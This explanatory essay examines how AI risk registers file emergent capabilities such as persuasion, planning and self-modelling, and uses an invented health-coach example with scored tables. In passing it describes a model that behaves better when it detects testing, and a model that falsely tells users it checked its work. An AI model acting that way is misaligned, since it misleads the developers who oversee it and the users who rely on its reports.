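# How AI risk registers classify emergent capabilities, and what follows from calling them defects

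## What a risk register is and what its categories decide

A risk register is a working list of what could go wrong for an organisation, with one row for each risk. Each row shows where the risk comes from, how likely and how serious it is, what the organisation does about it and who is responsible for it. Banks, hospitals and government departments keep registers, and so do companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI).

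Anyone who writes a risk register for AI has to include the product's own general abilities. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have become better at persuading people, planning and representing facts about themselves as developers trained bigger models for longer. Often nobody specified these skills in advance, and researchers call them emergent capabilities. Customers pay for the models partly because of them, but they can also do harm. Some published frameworks list them among failures or malfunctions. Others treat them as sources of risk, as thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, or as abilities that people could misuse.

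### Registers and taxonomies

Risk registers are loosely defined. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a register as "a repository of risk information", a phrase taken from a federal budget circular. The *Risk Register* entry in the IADC Lexicon, an oil-industry glossary, gives a more practical definition, a tool to "log, follow up and close out relevant risks", which means that a row can end. The current risk management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints in full, has no entry for "risk register", and organisations largely choose their own columns.

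Proposed risk registers for AI differ in what they record. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers of the most capable models record each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, warning indicators and an action plan. The sample register in *AGENTSAFE* (2025), for a medical diagnosis system, starts each row with a capability. One row lists collusion as a risk of several AI agents being able to work together. In its example, a doctor-agent and a pharmacy-agent unintentionally authorise a prescription that nobody has checked.

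A risk taxonomy is a scheme of categories that people use to choose and sort the entries in a register. It lists no owners, scores or deadlines. The largest one for AI is probably in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, which sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. It puts persuasion under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", inside a domain on safety, failures and limitations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a taxonomy as an aid to finding risks, which people then record in the register. It also repeats a warning from earlier work that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness.

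Quinn and colleagues describe a risk register's category column as a way to group rows by theme, which helps when a large organisation merges its departments' registers. On that description, the category is little more than a filing aid.

### The columns of a row

Most of the vocabulary for the other columns comes from ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), a standard for organisations of any kind. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. An example from Quinn and colleagues shows how the parts fit together. Building work severs a fibre-optic cable laid without protective conduit, the data centre loses its connection, and the company's financial systems go down.

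The building work is the risk source, meaning an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. The cutting of the cable is the event. The loss of the financial systems is the consequence, an outcome of the event that affects the organisation's objectives. Conduit would have been a control, which is any measure that maintains or modifies risk, though ISO notes that controls do not always work as intended. A risk source need not be a fault, as the building work shows, and much of the disagreement about AI abilities depends on the difference between the two.

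Likelihood is the chance of something happening, whether measured or estimated. ISO 31000 does not define severity, but product-safety standards do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) quotes ISO/IEC Guide 51, in which risk combines the probability of harm with "the severity of that harm". A register that follows Guide 51 covers only harms, while one that follows ISO 31000 can also cover gains.

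Many registers score both impact and likelihood from one to five. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) use the example of an imaginary research assistant that searches the web. They score the risk that a malicious website hijacks it with hidden instructions at four for impact and five for likelihood. Their imaginary company acts only on risks that score at least three for impact and four for likelihood, which cuts the list from 38 applicable risks to ten. A difference of one point on a rough scale can therefore decide whether a company acts on a risk.

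The remaining columns record the risk owner and the residual risk. The risk owner is accountable for managing the risk and has the authority to do so. Residual risk is what remains after treatment, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that it can include unidentified risks. An organisation may accept the residual risk, but the risk stays on the register, since NIST's glossary entry for *Risk Register* counts accepted risks as current.

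### Three abilities

Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. It can help a smoker quit, but it can also lead a patient to refuse a medicine they need.

Planning is the ability to turn a broad instruction into steps and to adjust them when something gets in the way. A research assistant uses it to decide what to look up and in what order. *Capability Risks*, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, lists among its harms a plan that ignores the unstated assumptions behind an instruction. For example, an assistant told to free up disk space might delete the only backups.

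Self-modelling is a model's ability to represent facts about itself, such as what it knows, what it is and whether someone is testing it. This ability can help users, since a model that recognises the limits of its knowledge can refer someone to a doctor instead of guessing. But if a model can tell when it is being tested, it may behave better in tests than in ordinary use, and its developer will then trust results that don't reflect how it usually behaves.

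### One row, written three ways

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and sells it as a health coach that talks with people about diet, exercise, smoking and medicines. The company tests the coach against human advisers and finds that it changes people's minds more often.

The example assumes that result, but the assumption is plausible. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference between models and humans (a standardised effect of 0.02). Results varied widely between settings, and the search for studies ended in May 2025, so the models are old. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) describes language models as outperforming humans in head-to-head comparisons. It studies how they use persuasive strategies in everyday conversations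 that do not necessarily call for persuasion, and a health coach could easily use such strategies in the same way.

The benefits are also plausible. The systematic review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* includes a twelve-month trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues that compared an AI-led diabetes prevention programme with one led by human coaches. About 64% of the AI group completed the programme, compared with 50% of the human-coached group, and nearly equal shares (12.6% and 12.4%) reached a joint target for weight loss and exercise. The trial did not isolate the effect of persuasion, so it supports the idea of the product more than any claim about persuasive ability. The wider evidence in the narrative review *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* is mixed, but somewhat more positive for short-term changes in health behaviour.

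All the numbers that follow are invented. In the company's test, the coach changes the minds of 30 people in 100, and human advisers change the minds of 20. The company's main worry is that a user stops taking a necessary medicine and falls seriously ill. It expects 60 such cases a year among 100,000 users. In 48 of them, the coach gets the medicine wrong and the user believes it. In the other 12, a dishonest reseller, a firm that offers the coach under its own brand, instructs it to steer users from their medicines to supplements. The number of cases is proportional to how often the coach changes minds. The coach also causes 600 users a year to give up smoking.

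Severity is four out of five throughout. Likelihood is one for fewer than 3 cases a year, two for 3 to 9, three for 10 to 29, four for 30 to 99 and five for 100 or more. The score is likelihood times severity.

| Invented figures, per 100,000 users a year | Defect | Risk source | Misuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Persuasion above the human rate | Persuasion together with bad advice | Resellers with access to a persuasive coach |
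| Event | The extra persuasion tips a user into stopping a medicine | A user stops a medicine on the coach's advice | A reseller uses the coach to turn a user against a medicine |
| Consequence | Serious illness | Serious illness | Serious illness |
| Cases within the row, before the control | 20 | 60 | 12 |
| Score before the control | 3 × 4 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Owner | Head of model training | Head of clinical safety | Head of reseller compliance |
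| Control | Retrain the model down to the human rate | Block advice on stopping or changing medicines; refer users to a pharmacist | Vet resellers, monitor their instructions, cut off offenders |
| Closing condition | A repeat test shows no more than 20 minds changed in 100 | None while the coach is on sale; review every quarter | Two quarters with no confirmed case |
| Cases within the row, after the control | 0 | 15 | 2 |
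| Residual score | 1 × 4 = 4 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| All cases that remain | 40 | 15 | 50 |
| Users who give up smoking | 400 | 600 | 600 |

Filing the ability as a defect implies that the product should not have had it, at least not to this degree. The fault is then the gap between 30 and 20, and the row goes to the people who can change the model. The gap accounts for a third of the 60 cases, which gives the starting figure of 20. Retraining removes the gap, the repeat test confirms this, and the owner closes the row with a score of 4. But 40 users a year still fall ill, because an adviser that is only as persuasive as a human still does harm when its facts are wrong, and no open row covers these users. After the retraining, a third of the people who would have given up smoking also carry on. ISO 31000 would let the company count that loss, but recording the ability as a fault gives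 people little reason to do so.

The risk-source version treats persuasion the way Quinn and colleagues' example treats building work. The ability is acceptable in itself, and the owner looks for places where it combines with something else to hurt people. Here the block on medicine advice stops three cases in four, whichever way they arise, because the company runs it where resellers cannot switch it off. The score drops only from 16 to 12, and the row stays open for as long as the company sells the coach. The table leaves out one drawback, which is that if the block catches too much, the coach can no longer persuade a reluctant patient to take the tablets.

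Under the misuse heading, the company focuses on the resellers instead of changing the ability. It can also share the risk, which ISO lists as a way to treat it, through contracts that make resellers pay for harm they cause. Vetting and monitoring cut the 12 cases to 2, but the row excludes the 48 cases in which the coach was simply wrong. The closing condition is also weaker than it looks, because two quarters without detected misuse may reflect either honest resellers or poor monitoring.

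So the risk-source row ends with the highest residual score but the fewest sick users. A director who read only the score column would credit the wrong teams. The arithmetic is correct, but each score measures the event in its own row, and the three headings led to three different events. The company's persuasion test could not have exposed the problem, because it yields only the 30 and the 20. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability tests show what a model can do but do not measure risk by themselves.

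The ranking depends on the invented figures. If resellers caused 48 of the cases and plain mistakes caused 12, vetting that worked equally well would leave 20 cases in all, close to the 15 that the block on medicine advice leaves.

A fair objection is that the category need not affect which controls a careful team chooses. The team would write separate rows for mistaken advice and dishonest resellers, and choose a control for each by looking at the events. The category could then be whatever made the register easy to sort, which is all that Quinn and colleagues ask of it. But people often settle the heading before they know all the events, then use it as a guide to which department should take the row and what that department should look for. Departments may also prefer headings that let them close rows. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar problem in how regulators classify whole AI systems.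 Poorly specified categories can lead to bad decisions about scope, and companies may exploit the definitions to lighten their obligations. Whether headings in risk registers also change what people do about an ability, or merely describe it, depends on how people behave.

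## Capability, propensity, hazard and defect

The health-coach company classified one ability as a defect, a risk source and an opening for misuse. Whether it could defend those classifications depends on what the terms mean, and they are easy to confuse. Four examples help distinguish them: a sharp kitchen knife, a car that pulls to the left, a language model that can deceive, and a language model that does deceive.

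### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model is able to do. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) tried to make that idea precise in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises their account as saying that a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". The quotation marks leave open whether a model has intentions. A model that can deceive might bluff well at cards or write convincing lines for a fictional swindler without ever having misled a user.

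A model can also have an ability without showing it. If a model shows no ability to deceive in a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warned that tests in general could not yet rule out a harmful capability. "The model can no longer deceive" is therefore a poor condition for closing an entry in a risk register.

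A propensity is what a model tends to do. A model with a propensity to deceive might regularly tell users that it has checked a calculation when it hasn't. According to the Singapore Consensus, testers have to look at capabilities to assess certain hazards, and at propensities to judge how likely those capabilities are to cause harm.

In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) express the difference between capability and propensity mathematically. For capability, they use a standard formula from educational testing, in which the probability of success at a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the probability changes, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always raises the probability of success. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ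 − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the result so that it peaks at 1. Success is then likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, a range they call the ideal band.

One example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 bet is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A model that is too risk-seeking picks the $500 bet and one that is too risk-averse picks the certain $10, so both choose badly. On a scale of risk aversion, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. With the parameter *a* set to 1, the rescaled formula gives a 100% chance of success in the middle of the band, roughly 50% at its edges and about 4% for a model that scores 3. Without the upper limit, the formula becomes the one for ability, and a model that scores 3 has a better than 99% chance of success.

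So a propensity can be too strong or too weak for a task, while a capability can only be too weak. This is one reason "defect" suits a propensity better than a capability. But the formula measures only success at the task, not harm to other people, so a swindle that works still counts as a success.

Experiments by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues modestly support the distinction. They tried to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable, information about propensities raised the average score from 0.673 to 0.693 for models under neutral instructions. On six ordinary benchmarks, it added 0.019 when the predictor had not been trained on the benchmark, and almost nothing when it had. The experiments covered a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion and a readiness to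 answer beyond one's knowledge, but not deception. Most of the twelve models also shifted their tendencies closely in line with written instructions. This result is more useful for a register, because it means that a company recording a propensity as a fault in the model should check who wrote the instructions.

An affordance is what a model's surroundings let it do. *All Science Papers*, a page by the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, describes affordances as "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world". It places them in a causal chain that runs from a model's capabilities and propensities, through its affordances, to its behaviour. For example, a deceptive model that can mislead only its testers in a sealed test can mislead thousands of strangers if it has an email account.

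Writers disagree about where ability ends and affordance begins. Khoo and colleagues define capabilities as the actions a system can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has. On that definition, an IT department can remove a capability by disconnecting the system's email account. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) calls abilities that come from outside tools extrinsic, and those the model itself has, whether or not anyone trained it for them, inherent. A register is easier to read if it uses "capability" for what the model can do and "affordance" for what its tools allow, because different people control the model and the tools.

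### Hazards and defects

Ziosi and colleagues describe a hazard, such as high voltage, as a risk source with an inherent property, condition or state that can cause harm if something activates it. They contrast hazards with risk sources that are not harmful in themselves, such as poor data and confusion about who has the authority to decide. A sharp knife is a hazard in this sense, but its sharpness is not a defect, because a knife needs to be sharp to cut well.

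A defect, in the engineering sense, is a departure from specification. A car's design requires it to run straight when the driver holds the wheel straight. If it pulls to the left, a mechanic can measure the deviation, correct it and finish the job. The pull is also a hazard, so an entry in a risk register can be both a hazard and a defect. The ability to turn left, however, is a capability that drivers want the car to keep.

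A specification that a dangerous ability would breach is harder to find. AI developers write detailed specifications, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as guides to how a model should behave. If one of these requires honesty, a model breaches it by deceiving users but not merely by being able to deceive them, because a rule about conduct does not limit ability. The document may not mention an emergent capability at all, since nobody specified that capability in advance.

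A company can specify an upper limit on a capability. The health-coach company in effect did so when it decided that its product should change no more minds than human advisers do. The coach's score of 30 in 100 was a defect only because of that decision. Someone who wanted a more persuasive coach could have set the limit at 35, and the same score would have met the specification.

The same output can count as an ability or a shortfall, usually depending on what the user asked for. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* gives the example of a model that generates falsehoods, which might show skill at fiction or a failure to produce the truth. Convincing lies are useful to a novelist writing a swindler's dialogue, but not to a patient asking about a dose.

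### Two safety standards for cars

Car makers have separate standards for systems that malfunction and systems that do harm while working as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the first part of the ISO 26262 series, covers hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of safety-related electrical and electronic systems. This includes both failed sensors and programming errors. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers harm that can occur when nothing has malfunctioned.

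The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) explains the split. The older series assumes that the intended function is safe, and covers faults that make the car deviate from it. But a car that relies on sensors and complex software can behave dangerously without any such fault. In one example, an automatic braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The standard calls the poor recognition a performance insufficiency, and the circumstances that led to the mistake a triggering condition. The specification can also be inadequate. If it is incomplete about following distance, a cruise control that meets it may drive too close to the car in front.

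The newer standard takes its definition of "hazard" from the older series but replaces the word "malfunctioning" with "hazardous". A company that used the older definition in its AI register would have nowhere to record a persuasive model that isn't malfunctioning.

ISO also concedes that one could interpret these insufficiencies as systematic faults, the older series' term for errors built into a design. It keeps the two separate because engineers address them with different measures. Car engineers therefore classify a problem partly by how they would address it, which is a sensible rule for an AI register too.

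Neither standard covers chatbots, but ISO 21448 is the better model for a general capability. If a software error drops the word "not" from the health coach's advice about stopping a medicine, that is a malfunction of the kind ISO 26262 deals with. But suppose every component works and the coach confidently gives wrong advice about a rare combination of drugs. In the terms of ISO 21448, its patchy medical knowledge is the performance insufficiency and the unusual question is the triggering condition. Persuasion makes the user more likely to follow the advice.

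An emergent ability also resembles what the standard calls an insufficiency of specification, which includes an incomplete specification that contributes to hazardous behaviour. If the company's documents never specified how persuasive the coach should be, the insufficiency would be in the documents, and the company could correct them without deciding that persuasion is a fault. It would still need a criterion for acceptable persuasion. Both standards use "unreasonable risk", meaning risk that is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The company cannot determine from a test result how persuasive a health coach may be, because that is partly a moral question.

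The ISO standard does not fit general-purpose models in several respects. It defines intended functionality as specified functionality, but customers use these models for tasks that nobody specified. A performance insufficiency is a limitation of technical capability, so the standard deals with cars that detect or calculate too poorly, whereas the worry about persuasion and planning is that a model may be too good at them.

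ISO 21448 also excludes cyberattacks and use intended to cause harm, though it covers careless misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while a driver-assistance system steers. It could therefore help with the health coach's mistakes about medicines, but not with the dishonest reseller.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares modern AI to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Nuclear engineers often calculate risk from component failure rates, but a neural network does not divide neatly into parts with known failure rates. The paper instead starts from a system's capabilities, specialised knowledge and affordances, and traces how each could lead to harm. The accompanying web page, PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, lists pathfinding, situational awareness and "psychosocial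 navigation" among the capabilities. These are close to planning, self-modelling and persuasion, and the method treats them as possible sources of hazards, without suggesting that the system has failed.

### Three tests for an entry

Three questions help decide whether a register entry describes a defect. Would a perfect version of the product lack the property? Can the maker remove the property without removing the product's intended function? And does the property cause harm alone, or only in combination with a propensity, an affordance or a bad intention?

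| Entry | Would a perfect version lack it? | Can the maker remove it and keep the purpose? | Does harm follow from it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knife is sharp | No | No | No, it takes a slip or an attacker |
| A car pulls to the left | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model can deceive | No, if it writes fiction or plays games | Only in part | No, it takes a tendency or an instruction |
| A model deceives its users | Yes | Yes, though training may not fully succeed | Yes |
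| A health coach persuades better than people do | Disputed | Only in part | No, it takes bad advice or a dishonest reseller |

The dispute in the last row is about the product's purpose. A perfect health coach would be very persuasive if it exists to change habits, but would hold back from persuading people if it exists to inform them and leave the choice to them. Asking what a perfect product would do won't settle that disagreement, but it does force the company to state the product's purpose.

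Whether the maker can remove a property depends on the property and on current techniques. The maker of an AI health coach could probably remove any detailed knowledge of nerve agents without customers noticing. But the coach needs to be able to explain, reassure and answer objections, and much of persuasion consists of these abilities. A register that lists both nerve agent knowledge and persuasion under "dangerous capabilities" does not show this difference.

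Nothing passes the test about harm if we take it literally, since even the car that pulls to the left causes harm only if it hits something. ISO 21448 offers a way around this because it treats the surrounding conditions as contributing factors, not as the source of harm. The test works if the register's author assumes ordinary conditions, such as traffic on the road, and asks whether harm needs anything more. Mistakes are an ordinary condition too, since every model makes some, so a persuasive coach will harm people in normal use. But the same persuasion would help them if the advice were correct.

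An entry is a defect if all three answers are clearly yes, and an ability that calls for care if all three are clearly no. When the answers are mixed, it often helps to rewrite the entry more narrowly. For example, "The coach is persuasive" gets mixed answers, but it can be narrowed to "The coach sounds equally sure whether or not it knows the medical facts." This describes a propensity that a perfect coach would lack, that the company could reduce without spoiling the product, and that misleads users in ordinary conversation.

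### The argument for the defect label

The argument for filing a dangerous capability as a defect is that the company trained the model, could foresee that the capability would harm people, and is better placed than anyone else to prevent that harm. On this view, a softer label would excuse the company from responsibility.

The company that trained a model may never have asked for a particular ability, and it seems odd to call that ability a mistake in carrying out a plan that did not mention it. The company can still be responsible for the ability, just as manufacturers answer for unplanned by-products such as an air bubble in a metal casting. But this responsibility does not show that the ability is a defect. An inspector rejects the casting because the bubble weakens the metal, whereas an ability to plan or persuade makes most models better at their work.

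Foresight is open to more doubt. The Singapore Consensus notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use, and a company cannot easily guard against an ability it doesn't know about. That excuse no longer applies once someone has tested the model. The health-coach company knew about the ability from its test result, so it needed to foresee only the harm. But foreseeing a harm gives a maker a reason to act, perhaps by supplying a sheath for a knife, without making the ability a defect. Nobody calls a knife's sharpness a defect because its maker can foresee cuts.

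The maker is best placed to deal with harms that can occur wherever the model is used, but less well placed to deal with those that arise in one clinic. A reseller writes the coach's instructions, a clinic decides which patients may use it, and an IT department connects it to patient records. Each of them can prevent harms that the maker never sees. But only the maker can retrain a closed model, and safeguards that leave the ability in place may not hold. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that hackers use dozens of prompting strategies to get language models to help with phishing and malware.

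Assigning responsibility for an ability does not require alleging fault, either. Khoo and colleagues call systems with more capabilities "inherently riskier" and ask for stricter controls on them, without suggesting that anything has gone wrong.

The worry about softer labels is better supported. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline such as a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. If the baseline keeps rising, total risk can grow while each release looks acceptable. A risk-source row that only compares the new model with the last one would miss this growth, but a fixed limit on total risk would prevent it whichever label the register used. A defect label can also let a company neglect a risk, as it did when the health-coach company closed its row too early.

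Together, these premises make a strong case that the maker must act. Calling an emergent capability a "defect" requires a further premise, that whatever a maker should have controlled is a fault in its product. American and European law each have their own tests for that step.

### The argument against it

The argument against calling an ability a defect is that people buy the product for that ability, and the maker cannot remove it without spoiling the product. The label also leads people to put controls in the wrong place and overlook the context in which harm happens.

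A product can be both useful and defective, like an electric heater that warms a room well but sometimes catches fire. The heater's maker can describe the defect without mentioning warmth, and an AI company should likewise be able to describe a defect without naming the whole ability. Someone might argue that the defect is the excess, since a health coach needs some persuasive skill but not enough to change 30 minds in 100. That position is coherent if the company can explain why the limit is 20 in 100, even though persuasion above that limit also helped people stop smoking.

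Hoffmann calls the difficulty of removing an ability the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". A model lacks the context to recognise a malicious purpose, so safeguards that stop it writing phishing emails will probably stop it writing some honest ones. Safeguards against malware may also make it worse at ordinary programming. Hoffmann limits the claim to the state of the art in 2025, and better techniques may weaken it. The claim is also stronger for broad skills like writing than for specialised knowledge.

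If a company cannot separate an ability's danger from its use, sometimes the whole product is defective and should not be on sale. That is a decision about release, and the company would have to weigh all the product's benefits and harms to make it. A register row for the training team's repair of one ability is the wrong place for that decision.

The objection about misplaced controls is that a defect label assigns the work to the people who train the model. In defence of the label, a repair to the model reaches every customer at once, while each clinic has to set up its own safeguards. But some harms have causes that repairing the model would not address. Hoffmann describes scheduling software that Starbucks used to match staff to predicted customer numbers. Workers' shifts changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely. Better predictions would not have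 solved this, because the company had set up the software to save money, not to give workers steady hours.

Hoffmann calls this integration harm, meaning harm from a working system in the wrong setting. It is one of six mechanisms the CSET study identifies from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The others are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm. Hoffmann then checked the categories against a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and biased results, played a part in 89 of them.

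The study concludes that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Hoffmann thinks the risk depends more on a system's context and on how people design, test and govern it. Hoffmann takes the 89 failures as a sign that organisations use AI for jobs it cannot yet do reliably. Many of those incidents would belong under "defect" in a register, but the problem was that the systems had too little ability.

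This is useful evidence against treating ability as a measure of danger, but "correlates" is too strong, because Hoffmann gives examples of harm from single-purpose systems and does not calculate a correlation. The database relies on journalists, who favour striking stories, and it cannot show how much harm each kind of system does per use. General-purpose models also account for more of the malicious misuse in the database than specialised systems do, which suggests that ability matters more for some mechanisms of harm than for others.

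Defenders of the defect label can also say they are worried about future harms. Past incidents cannot include a disaster that only a stronger model could cause, and a company shouldn't wait for one before it acts. That is a good reason to test for dangerous abilities and record them, but it doesn't make context less important. Ziosi and colleagues object to judging risk by capability alone because it often leaves out outside factors, such as who might want to attack. It would also have made past harms easy to miss, since a company that ranked its software by general ability would probably have put a shift scheduler near the bottom.

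## Whether emergent capabilities can be foreseen

A company is easier to excuse for an ability that surprised everyone than for one it could have expected. The word "emergent" suggests surprise, and people sometimes treat it as proof. One panellist in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, calls dangerous capabilities an emergent property of scaling, "which makes them difficult to predict and control". Whether being emergent makes a capability difficult to predict and control depends on what "emergent" means.

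### The 2022 definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In the paper's graphs, scores stay close to random guessing as models grow, then rise well above it past a certain size. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, got almost no sums right when adding three-digit numbers. The version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did much better.

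Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Their best evidence comes from Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was at fault. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much computation. PaLM beat guessing, which showed that GPT-3 had failed because it was too small.

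The definition of an emergent ability does not depend on whether researchers intended it. The list of emergent abilities includes following written instructions, which researchers had deliberately trained a model to do, although the training helped only in large versions. It also includes an early form of self-modelling, in which a model is asked how likely its own answer is to be right. This worked better than standard methods only at 52 billion parameters. Size alone did not determine when an ability appeared, since a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat guessing on 14 tasks where two larger models did no better than guessing.

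### Sudden scores and gradual improvement

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a test gives credit only if all ten tokens of an answer are correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability p¹⁰.

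| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that all ten are right (p¹⁰) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.1 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in equal steps, the model makes one fewer mistake at each step. The pass rate hardly changes at first, then gains 24 percentage points between 0.8 and 0.9. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At p = 0.5 the model passes about once in a thousand attempts, so a test with 100 questions has a 91% chance of recording no passes, while a test with 10,000 questions would record about ten. A small model that seems to lack an ability may just succeed too rarely for the test to detect it.

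Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 and its successors, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, performance improved steadily instead of jumping. When they tested the models on more questions, even the smallest scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They conceded that tokens are not really independent, and they did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

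Later work found jumps that a change of scoring does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Scores on two multiple-choice exams stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Developers can track the loss during training, but they learn that value only after some model has passed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

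Chance may explain some of the rest. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layers of a small model at random and retrained it on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times with the same recipe. When questions made up a tenth of the material, some copies scored close to zero because they never learned the answer format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous score. A model three times the size learned the format every time. On this account, the probability of acquiring a skill rises gradually with size, but any single model either has the skill or lacks it. Even a perfect forecast could therefore only tell a company training one very large model how likely that model is to acquire the skill. The models in these experiments were small,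 and chance may matter less in the largest ones.

For a risk register, a score that rises smoothly is no more accurate than one that jumps, because many harms are all-or-nothing. A ten-step cyberattack fails if any step goes wrong. If a model's success rate at each step rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the number of successful attacks more than triples. The danger can therefore increase suddenly even when the underlying skill has grown steadily. But a developer that had been measuring the individual steps would have had good reason to expect the increase.

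### How far forecasts miss

Extrapolating from small models works for some tasks but fails for many. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which other researchers had tested models of various sizes. Only 18 (39%) showed improvement smooth enough for safe extrapolation. On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, fell or followed no trend. Modest differences in set-up could also change the pattern. One test of common sense gave a clean trend in one study and an erratic one in another.

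In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual loss with measures that draw on examples of expert problem-solving. They predicted models' accuracy across an 18-fold increase in training computation with roughly half the error of existing methods. But developers also train models further after initial training, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which this further training brings out latent abilities. Models with similar amounts of initial training can therefore differ widely in capability.

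Forecasts for finished products face all of these problems at once. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on 38 existing models, fitting each method to older models and predicting newer ones. The method it chose has two steps. First, a straight line uses a leading model's release date to predict its rating on a website where people vote on pairs of answers. Then an S-shaped curve converts that rating into a test score. The typical error on past models was 9.5 percentage points. The paper used this method to forecast scores for January 2026.

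Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the outcomes, along with the predictions of 421 people surveyed about that year. Most had some experience in AI, and many were worried about its risks. Where the table gives two starting scores, the second includes o3, an OpenAI model whose results came out around the time of the survey.

| Test | Starting score | Forecast by Pimpale and colleagues | Median survey forecast | Result for 2025 |
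|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 72% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | None | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | None | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues assume that people work hard to get the best out of each model. For a simple set-up, they predicted 54% on SWE-Bench Verified and 55% on Cybench. The comparison is rough because set-ups differ, but both groups were far more accurate than a forecast of no change, which would have been 47 points out on Cybench. Both groups also underestimated hacking, the ability on the list that most obviously belongs in a risk register.

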